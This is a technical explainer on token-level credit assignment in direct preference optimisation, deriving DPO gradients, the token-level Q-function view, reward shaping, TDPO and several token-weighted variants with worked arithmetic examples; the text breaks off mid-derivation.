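# Token-level credit assignment in direct preference optimisation: which tokens carry the preference signal

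## How DPO turns a preference between two responses into changes to single tokens

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then raises the model's probability of giving that response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it.

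The preference is between whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Token-level credit assignment is the problem of identifying which tokens made one response better than the other. Standard DPO does not address this problem and applies the same coefficient to every token of both responses. Some later methods give each token its own weight.

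### Token probabilities, preference pairs and the reference model

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It first computes a raw score for each vocabulary entry, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. After "24 − 5 =" a competent model might put 0.70 on "19" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write a response, the model draws a token, appends it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens, and its log-probability is a sum:

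    log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the response, y_t the token at position t, and y_<t the tokens before it.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen (preferred) and one rejected. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue experiments, contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each ends with two replies from a large language model and a label showing which one a human preferred, but not why.

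Training uses a policy, which is updated, and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, usually a model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. RLHF needs the reference model because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained only to maximise reward drifts away from such text or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, beta times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference model's. A large beta keeps the policy close to its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model, but it starts from the same objective and so keeps the reference model and beta.

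### From a preference to a loss

To connect rewards with labels, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r and that people prefer the first response to the second with probability

    P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = sigmoid(r1 − r2)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

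The next step is the one that makes DPO possible. For any reward function, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/beta), and then divided by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. But the formula also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

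    r(x, y) = beta × log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + beta × log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share Z(x), which cancels in the Bradley–Terry reward difference. The remaining terms contain only quantities that the two models can compute.

The remaining log-ratio splits into tokens. Write a_t for the token log-ratio, the log-probability that the policy gives token t minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it in the same context. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its a_t, and the margin of the pair is

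    M = beta × ( Σ_t a_t over the chosen response − Σ_t a_t over the rejected response )

The DPO loss for the pair is −log sigmoid(M), which falls as the margin grows. The original derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) instead treats it as a sequence of choices, where the state is the text so far and each action appends one token. This derivation reaches the same sum, but also lets us read each term as a reward for its token.

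Training follows the gradient of this loss. The slope of −log sigmoid(M) with respect to M is −sigmoid(−M). M rises by beta for each unit of a_t in the chosen response and falls by beta for each unit in the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so its half of each a_t has no gradient. The direction in which a training step moves the policy's parameters is then

    beta × sigmoid(−M) × [ Σ_t ∇ log π(chosen token t) − Σ_t ∇ log π(rejected token t) ]

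with each token's probability conditional on its own prefix. The bracket pushes every chosen token up and every rejected token down. In front of it stands the same number for all of them, beta × sigmoid(−M).

The factor sigmoid(−M) is the gate. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every a_t is zero, so the margin M is zero and the gate is 0.5. At a margin of 4, the gate is 0.018 and the pair contributes almost nothing. At a margin of −2, where the policy favours the wrong response, the gate is 0.88. In the 2023 paper's experiments, a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. But each pair has only one gate, which depends on how well the policy separates the two whole responses and applies the same factor at every position.

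### Equal coefficients, unequal updates

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, call the shared coefficient DPO's isotropic scaling assumption. They also warn that tokens with equal coefficients can still have different gradients, a difference that comes from the softmax.

If the policy gives a token probability p, the token's log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p as its own logit rises. It falls at a rate of p_v as the logit of another vocabulary entry v rises, where p_v is the probability of v. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) writes this out for DPO, where a training step raises the logit of a chosen token in proportion to beta × gate × (1 − p) and lowers every other logit at that position in proportion to beta × gate × p_v. For a rejected token the signs flip, so its own logit falls and all the others rise, with the most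 likely ones rising most.

The total size of the push is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components. The token's own logit contributes 1 − p, and the other logits contribute the sum of their probabilities, which is also 1 − p. The norm is therefore 2(1 − p) before it is multiplied by the common coefficient, as *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) derives. Under the same coefficient, a token at p = 0.10 gets ninety times the push of a token at p = 0.99 (1.8 versus 0.02, before multiplication). *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same two terms for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to one prompt.

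The push on a token therefore changes differently on the two sides of a pair. As training raises the probability p of a chosen token, 1 − p shrinks, and so does the push on it. The push on a rejected token grows towards 2 as the token's probability falls, and only the gate limits it.

These results concern gradients with respect to logits, but training changes the network's parameters. Dutulescu and colleagues note that rescaling a token by its logit norm does not normalise its parameter gradient. A confidently predicted token's probability can also change when its own gradient is small, because the updates for other tokens alter the same parameters. Still, the pattern seems to carry over to parameter gradients, though as a measured tendency rather than an identity like 2(1 − p). *ConfPO* (2025) reports that the parameter gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be larger when the model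 is less confident in the token. That gradient equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and the paper attributes most of the variation to the denominator.

So DPO does treat tokens unequally, but by the policy's surprise at them, which need not have anything to do with the label.

### A wrong sum with seven right tokens

An invented example makes this concrete. The prompt is "What is 6 × 4 − 5?". The chosen response is "24 − 5 = 19" and the rejected one is "6 × 4 = 24, so 18". For simplicity, count every number, symbol and word as one token. The rejected response then has eight tokens, and only the last is wrong. Set beta to 0.1, roughly the usual value, and stop the training at a point where the two models give these probabilities:

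| Response | Token | Reference model | Policy (p) | a_t | 2(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| Chosen | − | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Chosen | 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Chosen | = | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Chosen | 19 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 1.20 |
| Rejected | × | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Rejected | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |
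| Rejected | = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Rejected | 24 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Rejected | , | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.92 |
| Rejected | so | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.11 | 1.28 |
| Rejected | 18 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 1.80 |

The chosen log-ratios add up to 0.28 and the rejected ones to −1.15. The margin is M = 0.1 × (0.28 + 1.15) = 0.143, and the gate is sigmoid(−0.143) = 0.464. Every token in the table therefore has a coefficient of magnitude 0.1 × 0.464 = 0.046. The coefficient is positive for every token in the chosen response and negative for every token in the rejected one, including the seven correct tokens as well as "18".

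The pushes on the rejected response's tokens add up to 5.58 before multiplying by the coefficient. The wrong answer gets 1.80 of that, about a third, and correct tokens get the rest. The connective "so" is harmless but gets 1.28, because the policy could easily have continued in some other way. The correct product "24" gets only 0.12 because the policy is confident in it, not because it is correct. A weaker model that gave it a probability of 0.5 would penalise it more than eight times as hard.

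The chosen response has the same problem. Its correct answer, "19", receives 0.46 out of 2.30, while the largest share goes to the opening "24", which in effect trains the model to skip the first step of the working.

The example depends on the two responses differing from the first token. If they had begun with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words would have cancelled exactly. Once the contexts differ, the responses can still interfere with each other, but the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Real pairs mostly differ early and in many places. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. It may contain valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and sensible formatting, and standard DPO penalises all of these along with the error.

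### One label for the whole response

A person can see at once that the rejected response in the arithmetic pair lost because of "18", but the training data don't record this. The loss depends on the rejected response only through the sum of its log-ratios, −1.15, and many policies share that sum. One of them keeps the first seven tokens at their reference probabilities and lowers only the probability of "18", from 0.20 to about 0.06. It has the same margin, gate and loss as the policy in the table, so the loss on this pair doesn't favour it, even though it has learnt something much more useful.

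Real responses make the shortage worse. Dutulescu and colleagues trained on about 209,000 pairs, each with up to 2,048 tokens of text, and Saini and colleagues cut their sequences off at 512 tokens. These are upper limits, but responses of a few hundred tokens are ordinary, and each pair still has only one label. Replacing the common coefficient with a weight for each token would change how hard training pushes that token and, through M, the gate for the pair. However, the label does not contain these weights, so they have to come from another source.

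Some preferences may not be traceable to particular tokens. People may reject a response because it is too long, because its tone is off, or because it leaves out a warning that the other one gives. In the last case, no token in the rejected response is at fault, so a method that always attributes the fault to some token will be wrong.

Training on many pairs partly makes up for the lack of information in a single pair about which tokens made a response better or worse. A connective such as "so" appears in both chosen and rejected responses, and over thousands of pairs the upward and downward pushes on its probability should largely cancel, while a habit that people consistently dislike is consistently pushed down. This is the best argument for leaving standard DPO as it is, but it is weaker for tokens that are wrong only in some contexts. For example, "18" is wrong after "24 − 5 =" and right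 after "24 − 6 =", so the policy has to learn the difference from the surrounding text, and there may be few pairs from which it can do so.

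## Why a token's log-ratio can be read as a reward

DPO's loss constrains only the sum of a response's token log-ratios, so calling beta × a_t the reward of token t is a further claim. Several methods for weighting tokens rely on this claim. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) and *Se-DPO* (2026) start by splitting the implicit reward into token terms, and *TGDPO* (2025) multiplies beta at each position by a function of a token reward. The justification comes from reinforcement learning, where a standard problem is to work out how much an early step contributed to a result that arrives only at the end.

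### Text generation as a decision process

A decision process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each action. In text generation, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action appends the next token, y_t. The only randomness is in the model's choice of token, and no state recurs because each is longer than the one before. The process stops at an end-of-text marker. Each token has a reward r(s_t, y_t), which may be zero for every token except the last.

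The value V(s) is the average total reward a policy collects from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, y) is that same average when the next token is y and the policy writes the rest, so it equals r(s, y) plus the value of the state that y leads to. The advantage, A(s, y) = Q(s, y) − V(s), measures how much better y is than the policy's average choice. In chess, a move that loses the queen has a large negative advantage, even though the reward comes only at the end of the game.

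Write Q* and V* for the functions of the policy that is optimal under RLHF's KL penalty. The value becomes a soft maximum over the possible next tokens:

    V*(s) = beta × log Σ_y π_ref(y | s) × exp(Q*(s, y) / beta)

With a small beta this is close to the highest Q*, and with a large beta it is close to the reference model's average Q*. The optimal policy is

    π*(y | s) = π_ref(y | s) × exp( (Q*(s, y) − V*(s)) / beta )

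This has the same form as the solution from which DPO starts, with one token in place of a whole response. Taking logarithms and writing out Q* gives the main equation of *From r to Q*, in which Rafailov and colleagues moved DPO to the token level:

    beta × a_t = Q*(s_t, y_t) − V*(s_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_t+1) − V*(s_t)

So if the policy is optimal, a token's implicit reward is its optimal advantage: the reward paid for the token itself, plus the change it makes to what the policy can still achieve. (The paper's own Q* also includes the term beta × log π_ref. Its Q* − V* is then beta × log π*, and subtracting the reference term gives the same equation.)

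### Rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one

*From r to Q* also proves that, for a given reference model and beta, token reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. Nothing follows the last token, so its reward determines its Q-value. The Q-values of all possible last tokens give the value of the state before them. That value and the rewards one step earlier give the Q-values there, and so on back to the prompt. To get from Q-values back to rewards, one subtracts the next state's value from each Q-value. The argument would fail if the text could return to an earlier state.

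A language model's logits can serve as a Q-function, up to a scale factor, because the softmax turns them into a policy in the same way that the optimal policy is obtained from Q*. Any language model is therefore optimal for some token reward function. This holds even for a model trained on randomly assigned labels, so the result establishes what a policy can represent without showing what it has learnt. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that the corresponding reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

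The DPO loss follows by adding up the main equation over a response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value after the end marker is zero, so

    Σ_t beta × a_t = Σ_t r(s_t, y_t) − V*(prompt)

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(prompt) cancels in the difference between them, as Z(x) did in the original derivation. The margin M is then the difference in total token reward, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the usual DPO loss. In principle, DPO can therefore fit any pattern of token rewards, including one that rewards intermediate steps, as long as people compare complete responses to the same prompt.

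### Four ways to divide the same reward

The intermediate values cancel in the sum but not in the individual terms, so the same total reward can be divided between the tokens in different ways. Suppose a model can answer "What is 6 × 4 − 5?" in only three ways, each consisting of a product, an answer and an end marker: "24 19 end", "24 18 end" and "26 21 end". The reference model starts with "24" or "26" with equal probability. After "24" it writes "19" or "18" with equal probability, and after "26" it always writes "21". A correct answer gets a total reward of 2, a wrong one gets 0, and beta is 1. Each cell of the table gives the rewards of the three tokens in order.

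| How the reward is divided | 24 19 end | 24 18 end | 26 21 end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end marker | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All on the answer | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| An advance of 5 on "24", paid back on the next token | 5, −3, 0 | 5, −5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Log-ratios of the optimal policy | 0.48, 0.57, 0 | 0.48, −1.43, 0 | −0.95, 0, 0 |

In every row, the correct response has a total reward 2 higher than each wrong one, so a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers it to any one of them with probability 0.88. The optimal policy is also the same in every row. It starts with "24" with probability 0.81 and then writes "19" with probability 0.88. Yet the reward for the correct answer "19" is 0, 2, −3 or 0.57, depending on the row.

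The rows differ by potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero after the end marker, and replace the reward by

    r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + Φ(s_t+1) − Φ(s_t)

This changes the total reward of every continuation from a given state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the differences between continuations stay the same. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such a change never alters the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

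The log-ratios in the last row come from choosing V* as the potential. Their sums are 1.05, −0.95 and −0.95, which are the original totals minus the prompt's value of 0.95. An advantage of this choice is that it assigns the loss to the token where the response went wrong. The response "26 21 end" loses 0.95 at "26", and "21" gets 0 because no token at that point could have made the answer correct. But V* is only one of many possible potentials, and rewarding only the final answer does not by itself assign 0.48 to "24".

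### What comparisons can reveal about token rewards

More data would not remove this freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, the equivalent of complete responses, determine the reward function only up to potential-based shaping, apart from rewards for steps that can never occur, which remain undetermined. The paper also shows that knowing an entropy-regularised optimal policy, a close relative of DPO's optimum, leaves the same freedom in a setting like text, where each action has only one outcome. Whole-response comparisons can therefore be enough to find the right policy even though they can never determine the annotators' token rewards.

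Comparisons of fragments would do more. If people could also compare single steps and partial texts, the same analysis says that their answers would fix the reward of every possible step. This supports collecting labels for parts of a response, but it assumes that people judge a fragment only by the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that they rarely do. In one of their examples every step costs 1 point and two short routes both cost 2, but one is optimal while the other reduces the best achievable total by 4. Most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues therefore use a regret model, in which the probability of a preference depends on summed advantages:

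    P(first beats second) = sigmoid( Σ A* over the first − Σ A* over the second )

Under the regret model, comparisons of fragments would give researchers information about advantages. But Knox and colleagues show that this model and the summed-reward model coincide when each step has a deterministic outcome, both sequences start in the same state and both run to the end. A pair of complete responses in DPO meets all three conditions, so researchers cannot tell from its label whether the annotator judged by summed reward or by regret.

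An optimal advantage can also replace the reward in further training, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee does not extend to a learnt advantage that contains errors. In 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that using the learnt advantage as a reward performed differently from acting on it directly. They traced nearly all of these differences to a bias towards or against ending the task. For text, the analogous problem would be a bias towards long or short responses. DPO itself has no second stage where this problem could arise, but a method that uses DPO's token rewards in another round of reinforcement learning does.

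### What follows for a trained model

At the optimum, a large positive log-ratio on a token means that the token improved the response's prospects under the reward for which the policy is optimal. Two alternatives after the same prefix can also be compared directly. In the example, the advantage of "19" exceeds that of "18" by 0.57 + 1.43 = 2, which is exactly the difference in what they lead to, and shaping cannot change it.

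A real policy is trained on a finite number of pairs, most of them seen only once. Its log-ratios are still exact advantages for some reward, as they are for any policy, but that reward need not resemble the annotators'. In the earlier arithmetic example, both equal-loss policies are optimal under the theory, each for its own token rewards, and the theory gives no reason to expect training to find the one that lowers the probability of only "18". *From r to Q* shows a few coloured summaries in which the log-ratios pick out inserted errors, but presents them only as qualitative evidence.

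The paper's main quantitative test of the theory uses search. If log-probabilities already include the value of what comes later, then the most probable continuation under a DPO model is also the best one under its reward, with the KL penalty included. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Keeping five candidate texts during the search instead of one raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as judge. With more candidates, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. The initial gain fits the theory but is only weak evidence about single tokens, because the search ranks candidates by their summed log-probabilities.

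Nor does the sign of a log-ratio tell good tokens from bad. If one draws tokens from the reference model at a given position, their average log-ratio is

    E_ref[ log(π / π_ref) ] = −KL(π_ref || π)

where the right-hand side is the token-level KL divergence with a minus sign. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average is below zero wherever the two models differ. An ordinary token, typical of what the reference model would have written, can therefore have a negative implicit reward without being a mistake. Measuring each token against this average instead of against zero leads to a different loss.

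### TDPO: an advantage measured from the reference model

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived that loss in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* and called the method TDPO. When they trained GPT-2 Large with DPO to continue film reviews favourably, the policy's next-token distributions drifted away from the reference model's much faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. They wanted a loss that controls this drift at every token.

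Their objective treats each prefix s separately and asks for the next-token distribution that maximises

    E_{y ~ π}[ A_ref(s, y) ] − beta × KL( π(· | s) || π_ref(· | s) )

Here A_ref is the ordinary advantage under the reference model: how much better things go if the next token is y and the reference model writes everything after it. The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q_ref(s, y) / beta) and divides by a constant Z(s). Rearranged, it reads

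    Q_ref(s, y) = beta × log( π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s) ) + beta × log Z(s)

Unlike DPO's Z(x), this constant depends on the prefix. The chosen and rejected responses have different prefixes once they diverge, so it does not cancel between them. The regret form of the preference model solves the problem. Zeng and colleagues show that for text the Bradley–Terry probability equals the sigmoid of a difference in summed advantages under any policy, the reference model included, because the values again cancel along each response. And an advantage is a Q-value minus the average Q-value at the same position. Both contain beta × log Z(s), so the constant disappears before anyone compares two responses. What remains is

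    A_ref(s_t, y_t) = beta × a_t + beta × KL( π_ref(· | s_t) || π(· | s_t) )

The KL term is the average log-ratio from above with its sign reversed, and it now serves as each token's baseline. Write SeqKL for the sum of these divergences over all positions of a response. The loss of the first variant, TDPO1, is then

    −log sigmoid( M − δ ),  with  δ = beta × SeqKL(rejected) − beta × SeqKL(chosen)

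The three-answer example shows that δ is part of the preference model, not a penalty added afterwards. The reference model finishes correctly half the time after "24", so Q_ref is 1 for "24" and 0 for "26", and TDPO's target policy starts with "24" with a probability of 0.73. The probability is 0.81 under the optimum in *From r to Q*, because there the improved policy finishes the answer. With "24 19 end" as the chosen response and "26 21 end" as the rejected one, the margin M under TDPO's target is 1.57. Since δ is −0.43, M − δ gives the correct value of 2. The two theories describe the same preferences with different policies, which is why their losses differ.

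### The stop-gradient and the second variant

The gate in TDPO1 is sigmoid(−M + δ), so a pair gets a stronger update when the policy has drifted further from the reference model along the rejected response than along the chosen one. The gradient of δ also directly moves the policy closer to the reference model along the rejected response, as intended, but further from it along the chosen one.

Adding a_t to the KL divergence at the same position cancels the softmax's normalising term. In TDPO1, this unwanted push on a chosen token's own logit is therefore 1 − p_ref, where p_ref is the token's probability under the reference model. In DPO the push is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the policy, so it fades as the policy becomes sure of the token. TDPO1's push does not fade this way, and only the gate can slow it down.

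Zeng and colleagues preferred stable training to fast training, and changed the loss in two ways to get the second variant, TDPO2:

    −log sigmoid( M − alpha × [ beta × SeqKL(rejected) − sg( beta × SeqKL(chosen) ) ] )

The stop-gradient operator sg keeps a term's value in the loss, where it still affects the gate, but lets no gradient through it. The push on chosen tokens therefore goes back to 1 − p, while the pull along rejected responses remains. The coefficient alpha sets the strength of the KL terms. Zeng and colleagues used 0.5 for most experiments, after finding that higher values made the reward hard to optimise.

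With these changes TDPO2 no longer follows from the preference model, because its gradient is not that of the derived loss, and with alpha at 0.5 its value differs too. Zeng and colleagues report better results for TDPO2 than for TDPO1, which supports controlling drift more than it supports the theory that led to it. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the derivation by adding the difference of KL terms to the loss of an image-and-text model as a separate term, outside the sigmoid. The printed formula gives this term the opposite sign, which may be a misprint, since minimising it would increase the drift on rejected responses.

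### Control at every token, but equal weights

Despite its name, TDPO still gives every a_t a weight of 1 in the margin and every KL divergence within a response the same coefficient, so it does not pick out tokens. It mainly changes where the probability taken from a rejected token goes. Under DPO, the other logits at that position rise in proportion to the policy's own probabilities, whereas under TDPO2 with alpha at 0.5 they rise in proportion to the average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This may help explain why Zeng and colleagues found more varied outputs.

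TDPO2 does little to improve credit assignment in the rejected response from the earlier example, "6 × 4 = 24, so 18". Before multiplying by the common coefficient, DPO lowers the logit of the wrong answer "18" by 0.90 and that of the harmless "so" by 0.64, while TDPO2 lowers them by 0.85 and 0.62. To shift the penalty from "so" to "18", a method has to weight the two positions differently. Later methods do this for the log-ratios, the KL terms or both.

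## What a weight on a token changes

To shift the penalty from "so" to "18", a method can multiply each token's log-ratio by its own weight w_t before adding the log-ratios up. The margin becomes

    M = beta × ( Σ_t w_t a_t over the chosen response − Σ_t w_t a_t over the rejected response )

The loss is still −log sigmoid(M), and weights of 1 give back standard DPO. If the weights are constants, a training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

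    beta × sigmoid(−M) × [ Σ_t w_t ∇ log π(chosen token t) − Σ_t w_t ∇ log π(rejected token t) ]

A token's coefficient is now beta × gate × w_t, and the push on its logits is w_t × 2(1 − p) before multiplying by the common factor. In the rejected response "6 × 4 = 24, so 18", suppose "18" has a weight of 4.5 and the seven correct tokens have 0.5 each, which keeps the average weight at 1. The push on "18" rises from 1.80 to 8.10, and the push on "so" falls from 1.28 to 0.64. The share of the total push on "18" rises from 32 to 81 per cent.

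Existing methods set token weights in very different ways. Saini and colleagues give very frequent tokens a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network alongside the policy to produce the weights. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares a token's probability under two other models. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttentionPO, which has the starting model judge which response is better and takes the weights from how strongly its verdict draws on each token. *Se-DPO* computes weights from the size of a token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty.

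The loss is nearly the same in all five cases, but the papers disagree about whether a large weight lets a token move away from the reference model or holds it close. The answer depends on the objective from which the loss is derived.

### A separate KL penalty at each position

RLHF uses one beta for the whole response. But the KL divergence between two models' distributions over responses is the expected sum of their token-level divergences, so the penalty can also vary from position to position. Let w(s) be the weight at state s, and choose the policy that maximises the expected value of

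    Σ_t [ r(s_t, y_t) − beta × w(s_t) × KL( π(· | s_t) || π_ref(· | s_t) ) ]

The best next-token distribution at each state has the same form as before, with beta × w(s) in place of beta:

    π*(y | s) = π_ref(y | s) × exp( Q(s, y) / (beta × w(s)) ) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms and solving for Q gives

    Q(s, y) = beta × w(s) × log( π*(y | s) / π_ref(y | s) ) + beta × w(s) × log Z(s)

The first term on the right is the weighted token reward that appears in the margin. The second is a nuisance term that does not cancel between two responses once they diverge, because log Z(s), like the constants in TDPO, depends on the prefix.

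They do cancel if Q includes the KL penalties still to come, as it does in *From r to Q*. The term beta × w(s) × log Z(s) is then exactly the value V*(s), and the equation becomes

    beta × w(s_t) × a_t = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_t+1) − V*(s_t)

The values then cancel as in the unweighted case. The weighted margin equals the difference in total reward, so the weighted loss needs no correction.

The three-answer example from the previous section confirms this. If beta and the first token's weight stay at 1 but the weight on the token after "24" drops to 0.5, the optimal log-ratios are 0.52 for "24", 0.68 for "19" and −1.14 for "26". The correct response "24 19 end" then has a weighted sum of 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.86, and "26 21 end" has −1.14. The difference is 2, which is the true difference in reward.

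### Correcting for the constants or dropping them

Christopoulou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues work with ordinary Q-functions, which leave out future KL penalties, so the constants do not cancel along the response. Both papers follow TDPO and use advantages instead, which removes log Z(s). A KL divergence remains, and its form depends on which model supplies the average Q-value that the advantage subtracts:

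    average under the reference model:  beta × w_t × [ a_t + KL( π_ref || π ) ]
    average under the policy:           beta × w_t × [ a_t − KL( π || π_ref ) ]

When the weights are 1, the first line is TDPO's advantage. In the three-answer example with the weight of 0.5, averaging under the reference model gives an uncorrected margin of 1.34, and the weighted KL terms add the missing 0.66.

The choice of average also affects training. The KL terms in the first line reward drift from the reference model along the chosen response and penalise it along the rejected one, while those in the second line do the opposite. Liu and colleagues average under the policy and get the second form, although their appendix reverses the divergence. Christopoulou and colleagues average under the reference model, which should give the first form, but they print the second. They also say their loss is equivalent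 to TDPO when all weights are 1, but the printed formula is not, so it may contain an error.

*Se-DPO* leaves the constants out. It treats each position as a separate problem with its own immediate reward, acknowledges in a footnote that the constants do not cancel, and calls the resulting loss an approximation. It argues that the weights are bounded and average 1 within each response, so a uniform increase in the weights cannot enlarge the error, but this does not show that the error is small.

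Huang and colleagues avoid position-wise constants by treating the whole response as a single choice. They replace its probability with a weighted product of token probabilities, which leaves one constant per prompt, and that constant cancels. But the usual proof that the resulting policy is optimal fails, because the weighted objective is not a KL divergence from the best policy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, call their solution near-optimal, and bound its distance from the true optimum.

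The bound is too loose to help. It limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses and so cannot exceed 1. The bound grows with the largest deviation of a weight from 1. In the paper's training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen responses average 357 tokens, and the most heavily weighted token has 9 per cent of the total weight on average. In a response with both of these values, that token's weight is about 33. For responses of this length, the bound falls below 1 only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00002, and a policy that close to the reference model has learnt almost nothing.

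### The weight may depend only on the preceding text

All of these derivations write the weight as w(s), a function of the text before the token. Christopoulou and colleagues state this condition openly. If the weight also depends on the token itself, the penalty at that position is no longer a multiple of a KL divergence, because different candidates have different coefficients. For positive weights, solving the problem again gives

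    beta × w_t × a_t = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_t+1) − V*(s_t) + beta × ( w̄_t − w_t )

where w̄_t is the average weight of the tokens that the optimal policy might write at that position. The last term is zero if all candidates share one weight. Otherwise it adds up along the response. With beta at 0.1, if a response's weights fall short of these averages by 10 in total, its weighted sum overstates its reward by 1.0, which is half of a margin of 2. On text sampled from the optimal policy the errors average out to zero, but preference pairs usually come from other models or from an earlier version of the policy.

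A weight that depends on later tokens causes a different problem: the penalty for writing a token is unknown until the response is complete. And if the weight also depends on the competing response, the same text can have different implied rewards in different pairs, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives each response only one. Most of the methods break the condition in at least one of these ways:

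| Source | What the weight depends on | Treatment of the constants |
|---|---|---|
| Christopoulou and colleagues, learned mask | Reference model's hidden states | Weighted KL terms |
| Christopoulou and colleagues, activation mask | Reference model's activations, standardised over the whole response | Weighted KL terms |
| Liu and colleagues | The token itself and the text before it | Weighted KL terms |
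| *Se-DPO* | The token itself, then rescaled over the whole response | Dropped |
| Huang and colleagues | Both complete responses | One constant per prompt, which cancels |
| Saini and colleagues | The token's type | No derivation from a KL objective |

Only the learned mask can meet the condition, and only if its network takes the hidden state used to predict the token, not the one computed with the token as input. The notation in *SparsePO* does not specify which hidden state the network uses. Liu and colleagues define their weight using the current token's reward, but their derivation assumes that the weight depends only on the position. Saini and colleagues accept that their mask changes the objective and do not claim to estimate the original one.

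A mask weight of exactly zero removes the KL penalty at that position, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the token with the highest Q-value. Christopoulou and colleagues therefore assume that the mask stays above a small positive number. But their network ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and these zeros make the mask sparse.

The losses can still be useful despite these problems, but the case for a method has to rest on its results, because the derivation covers a different kind of weight from the one the method uses.

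### Whether a large weight holds a token or moves it

Huang and colleagues write that their penalty gives the policy more freedom on tokens of low importance and constrains it strictly on important ones. They admit that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that important tokens dominate the reward and so invite over-optimisation. In an appendix on the gradient, they write that tokens with higher weights get larger updates, so the model learns more from them. *Se-DPO* claims that a large weight, which it calls credit, lets the policy move further from the reference model.

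The *Se-DPO* claim rests on an algebraic slip. The paper gives each position its own KL coefficient beta_t and finds, apart from the constant, that a token's reward is beta_t × a_t. It then defines the credit as c_t = beta / beta_t, so that a large credit means a weak penalty. Substituting this definition gives

    reward of token t = beta × a_t / c_t

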